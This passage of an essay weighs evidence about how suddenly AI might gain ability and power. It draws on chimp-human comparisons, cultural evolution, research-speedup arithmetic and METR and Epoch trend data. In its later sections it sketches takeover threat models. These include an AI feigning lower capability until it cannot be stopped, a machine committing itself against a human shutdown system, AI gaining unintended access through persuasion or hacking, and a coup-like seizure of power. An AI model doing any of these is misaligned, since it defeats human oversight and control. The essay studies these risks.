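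The second explanation has a problem too. Natural selection may have had trouble getting language started, because language is useless to a lone speaker and listeners need some protection against lies. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar obstacles, often by starting with close relatives. Ngo finds it hard to see why culture should have been different if it would have been so useful.

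In Boyd and Richerson's fitness valley, copying can't spread until it is already common, which suggests that the first two explanations may be partly the same. Natural selection doesn't favor a trait for its future benefits, so the population stays where it is. If so, whether AI has similar valleys and whether developers would cross them matter more than how clever chimps are.

### Can developers miss something big?

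Ngo was more doubtful about the second claim, that developers will keep finding the simple improvements. His main example was neural networks, which most AI researchers neglected after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks. In 2012 a large neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Developers had wanted useful systems all along, but most of them had been working on other methods.

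AI Impacts found that sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology, which supports Christiano's view. Ngo thinks AI may be an exception because computing power keeps growing while a good idea remains undiscovered, so the jump is bigger the later somebody finds the idea. Suppose an idea makes computers ten times as effective. A developer with enough computing power for one unit of ability would gain nine units, while a developer with enough for 100 would gain 900. But if more computing power reduced the need for good ideas, its steady growth would make progress smoother.

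A network also gains abilities as by-products of training. Developers choose something measurable to train it on rather than designing its abilities one by one. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict text and could then translate between languages to some extent. In this respect, training is more like evolution than Christiano's argument suggests.

Ngo also mentions a good reason to expect smooth progress. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, so one missing ability can make its other talents worthless. An AI can be useful despite large gaps in its abilities, because people can fill them. Companies can therefore earn money from half-finished AI, which gives them a reason to keep improving it.

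### Shah's physics student

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the comments on Ngo's post. He thought it obvious that simple changes to chimps would have made them better at culture, and asked, "How else did humans evolve?" He believed that what matters for AI is what the process of improvement selects for.

Shah gives the example of someone who studies physics for years and then needs abstract algebra for a project on general relativity. The student learns the algebra quickly because of their practice with mathematics. A graph would show a sudden jump in the student's ability in algebra but steady progress in physics. It would be odd to say that the student had overlooked algebra, because learning it had never been the goal. In the same way, evolution was selecting for reproduction, and culture jumped when it became relevant to reproduction.

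Shah therefore thinks that even developers as short-sighted as evolution would make continuous progress in usefulness if they always selected for it. He also questions Ngo's assumption that ignorance makes jumps more likely. Nuclear weapons, for example, arrived suddenly because physicists had come to understand something fundamental.

Ngo suggested a thought experiment in which somebody breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah thought their progress would be much smoother than our ancestors' was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it wouldn't be.

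Shah is right that the human jump looks less mysterious once we consider what natural selection rewarded. But his conclusion that AI progress will be continuous also depends on small improvements in design producing only small improvements in usefulness. Neural networks in 2012 are a counterexample, at least for recognising pictures. Even if a breeder always picked the most promising monkey, a small change in the brain could make a large difference to what monkeys can do.

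### A bottleneck between generations

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, gives a more specific explanation of the human jump in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He writes that an animal learns throughout its life, but everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Only its genes remain, and they change very slowly. Humans got around this limit by passing on some of their knowledge through culture.

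Pope roughly estimates how large the waste was. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion during a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one adjustment to the genes. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large network instead of training and deleting billions of small ones. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9 as much as the new one. Even if developers could reuse all of that work perfectly, they would gain the equivalent of only about 11% more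 computing power.

Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about how fast AI will improve. He imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Those explosions would give other carmakers no reason to worry that cars in general tend to explode.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's account of evolution in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). He points out that animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In some parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which should help with imitation. If animals already had these ways around the bottleneck and the benefit was so large, it is strange that they didn't use them more.

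Kulveit suggests that something else may have changed. Perhaps culture became a second kind of evolution, in which ideas competed and spread between brains, and happened to produce the use of fire, language and trade. Or perhaps our ancestors found one short, specific trick that made the rest possible. If we don't know which happened, we can't rule out an equivalent in AI.

The evidence on animals favours Kulveit. Chimps learned from one another how to use the peanut machine, and even bumblebees can learn from others what they wouldn't discover alone. But a weaker form of Pope's argument survives. One commenter replied to Kulveit that animals can't pass on much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. The bottleneck can be severe even if animals pass on some knowledge, and the models of cultural thresholds show how widening it slightly could let knowledge build up for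 thousands of years.

Kulveit also thinks AI wastes more learning than Pope acknowledges. A user could explain something new to GPT-4, but the explanation would be lost when they opened a new conversation. Most models still don't learn while people use them. A reliable way to merge what millions of copies learn in use would remove a bottleneck similar to the one Pope describes. The gain might be modest, since many users ask for similar things, but Pope's 11% doesn't include it.

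Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks it could happen if AI systems did more and more AI research, or if they collected their own training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than people do. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and thinks evidence from current AI is a better guide to them than evolution.

### Would one better machine be enough?

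Vinding uses the history of culture to argue against a sudden local takeoff, in which a single AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world. In his view, human power came from brains, culture and technology developing together over thousands of years. He therefore expects a better "brain" in one machine to achieve much less on its own than people would predict if they thought better brains alone gave humans their power. He also thinks that what we know about economic growth makes a sudden local takeoff unlikely. He worries that people who expect one all-important machine will neglect wider changes in culture and institutions.

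This argument is convincing for a mind that starts with nothing. A genius born 100,000 years ago had no books, no metal and nobody to teach her mathematics. An AI today starts with much of what humans have written. It can use existing computers and laboratories, and with access to money it can hire people and order equipment. Our ancestors needed thousands of years to build these things, but AI doesn't have to rebuild them. Slow human progress is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to gain power slowly.

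Vinding can still rightly point out that other people and other AI systems can use the same libraries and factories, so these don't by themselves put one machine ahead of everybody else. He can add that a machine that needs a factory also needs the people who run it, and they may take months to do what it wants or refuse.

A small lead matters more when everyone is improving quickly. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another, and both improve at the same rate. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the same lead amounts to six doublings, which makes the leader 64 times as capable. A local takeoff is therefore much more plausible if AI greatly speeds up its own development, unless rivals can quickly copy the leader's methods.

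### AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky thinks past growth rates are a bad guide because humans did all the research behind them. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would get through a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and he asks why such minds should still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so he expects research to speed up gradually before it speeds up enormously.

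In September 2026, OpenAI said that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This measures how much OpenAI uses agents but not how much they achieve, since an agent can work for days and produce nothing useful.

The share of research tasks that agents can complete without help would be a more useful figure, because research speeds up only if people have less left to do.

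A simple calculation with invented percentages gives a rough idea of how much this share could matter. Suppose all research consists of equally long tasks, and agents do a share *s* of them instantly. People then have to do only the remaining 1 − *s*, so research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast:

| Share of tasks that agents complete | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
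| 90% | 10 times as fast |
| 99% | 100 times as fast |

A real speedup would be smaller, because agents need time to do their tasks and people have to check the results. Many experiments also need scarce computing power, however quickly someone sets them up.

The pattern is more useful than the exact numbers. Going from 25% to 50% makes research one and a half times as fast, while going from 90% to 99% makes it ten times as fast. Steady progress in what agents can do could therefore speed up research late and rather suddenly. AI could be a mediocre researcher before it is a great one, as Christiano expects, and still bring the sudden change Yudkowsky expects.

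### Has progress already sped up?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update to these estimates, reports that this length used to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. For more recent models, it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

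Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, came from a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies' recent training may not have focused on such conditions. If so, abilities improve fastest where developers direct their training, and an ability that nobody had trained for could improve suddenly if developers began to focus on it. Christiano thought that such changes in selection pressure wouldn't affect AI development as a whole.

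These data are strong evidence that AI progress doesn't have to continue at its old pace. They can't show whether the acceleration will last, or how much of it came from AI helping with research. Epoch AI points out that several changes came within the same few months, including more training by trial and error and more computing power for each answer, so their effects are hard to separate.

Economic data can't settle the question yet. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, but Christiano didn't predict that it would be by 2026. Yudkowsky wouldn't expect economic data to give much warning anyway, since regulators can keep a useful technology off the market for years, and an AI that wanted power could pretend to be less capable until nobody could stop it.

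Unlike evolution, people can also choose to go more slowly. In Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A forecast that treats the speed of takeoff as fixed leaves out such decisions. However, a company may hesitate to slow down if its rivals don't.

### Chimps don't rule leopards

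A sudden rise in ability would lead to a sudden rise in power only if ability brings power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post, objects that the chimp analogy relies on a single pair of species. Chimps live alongside leopards and, in some places, lions. They are presumably cleverer than both, but they don't rule either, and leopards sometimes kill them. Its author, who claims no expertise in animals, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest species in an area controls the others.

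The author concludes that humans came to dominate other species not just by being smarter, but by crossing some divide that other species haven't. The author considers it an open question whether there is another such divide between humans and AI.

Commenters offered several explanations of the divide. One thinks that intelligence became decisive when it let our ancestors make weapons better than other animals' natural ones, and that a bow was enough. Another puts more weight on knowledge that accumulates across generations. Both explain why chimps don't rule leopards, since a chimp may be cleverer than a leopard but has little more than its own body to fight with. They also make the comparison less reassuring about AI, which would not start in the chimp's position because humans have already invented the weapons and written down the knowledge.

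A third commenter points out that the smarter side can lose even when both sides are equally strong. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but a crash is the worst result for both. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other has to swerve, however clever they are. People could use the same tactic against a machine, for example by building a shutdown system that nobody can cancel once it starts. But a machine could commit itself too, perhaps more convincingly than a person, if others could inspect its program.

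### From intelligence to power

The writer David Chapman, quoted by another commenter on the LessWrong post, argues that humans were no more powerful than chimps for hundreds of thousands of years. He says technology that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently without any increase in innate intelligence. He is right about the last few thousand years, but his claim about earlier humans goes a little too far. People had spread across most of the world long before farming, and many large animals died out around the time people arrived in Australia and the Americas. A changing climate may have contributed to the extinctions, but chimps never had a comparable effect.

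The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans have gained it mainly through knowledge and tools. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing but deny that its power has to increase too. An AI that designs excellent bridges has no power over a city unless somebody lets it control the money, machines or people needed to build them. They therefore think people should concentrate on limiting the power of AI systems.

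Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, likewise argues that Bostrom's comparison with gorillas gives listeners a picture of helplessness but doesn't explain how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who may oppose it. Being very good at chess, for example, doesn't give someone control over anything outside the game.

One reply is that some abilities are ways of getting power. A system that is better than people at persuasion, making money or breaking into computers could gain access that nobody meant to give it. Another reply is that people have strong reasons to give AI power. A company whose staff approve every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and an army may face the same choice. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction therefore shows where people could stop AI from becoming powerful, but it doesn't show that they will.

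AI depends on electricity, chips and data centres that people run. This gives humans a kind of control over AI that chimps never had over our ancestors, who didn't depend on chimps for food, tools or permission. That control weakens as people come to depend on AI. A hospital, for example, can't easily switch off an AI system that schedules its operations and orders its drugs.

Power can also change hands suddenly after building up slowly. Before a military coup, a government may spend decades giving its generals soldiers, weapons and control of communications. The generals can then take over in one night without any sudden gain in intelligence. If people gave AI systems a similar position, the systems could seize power suddenly even after a gradual takeoff.
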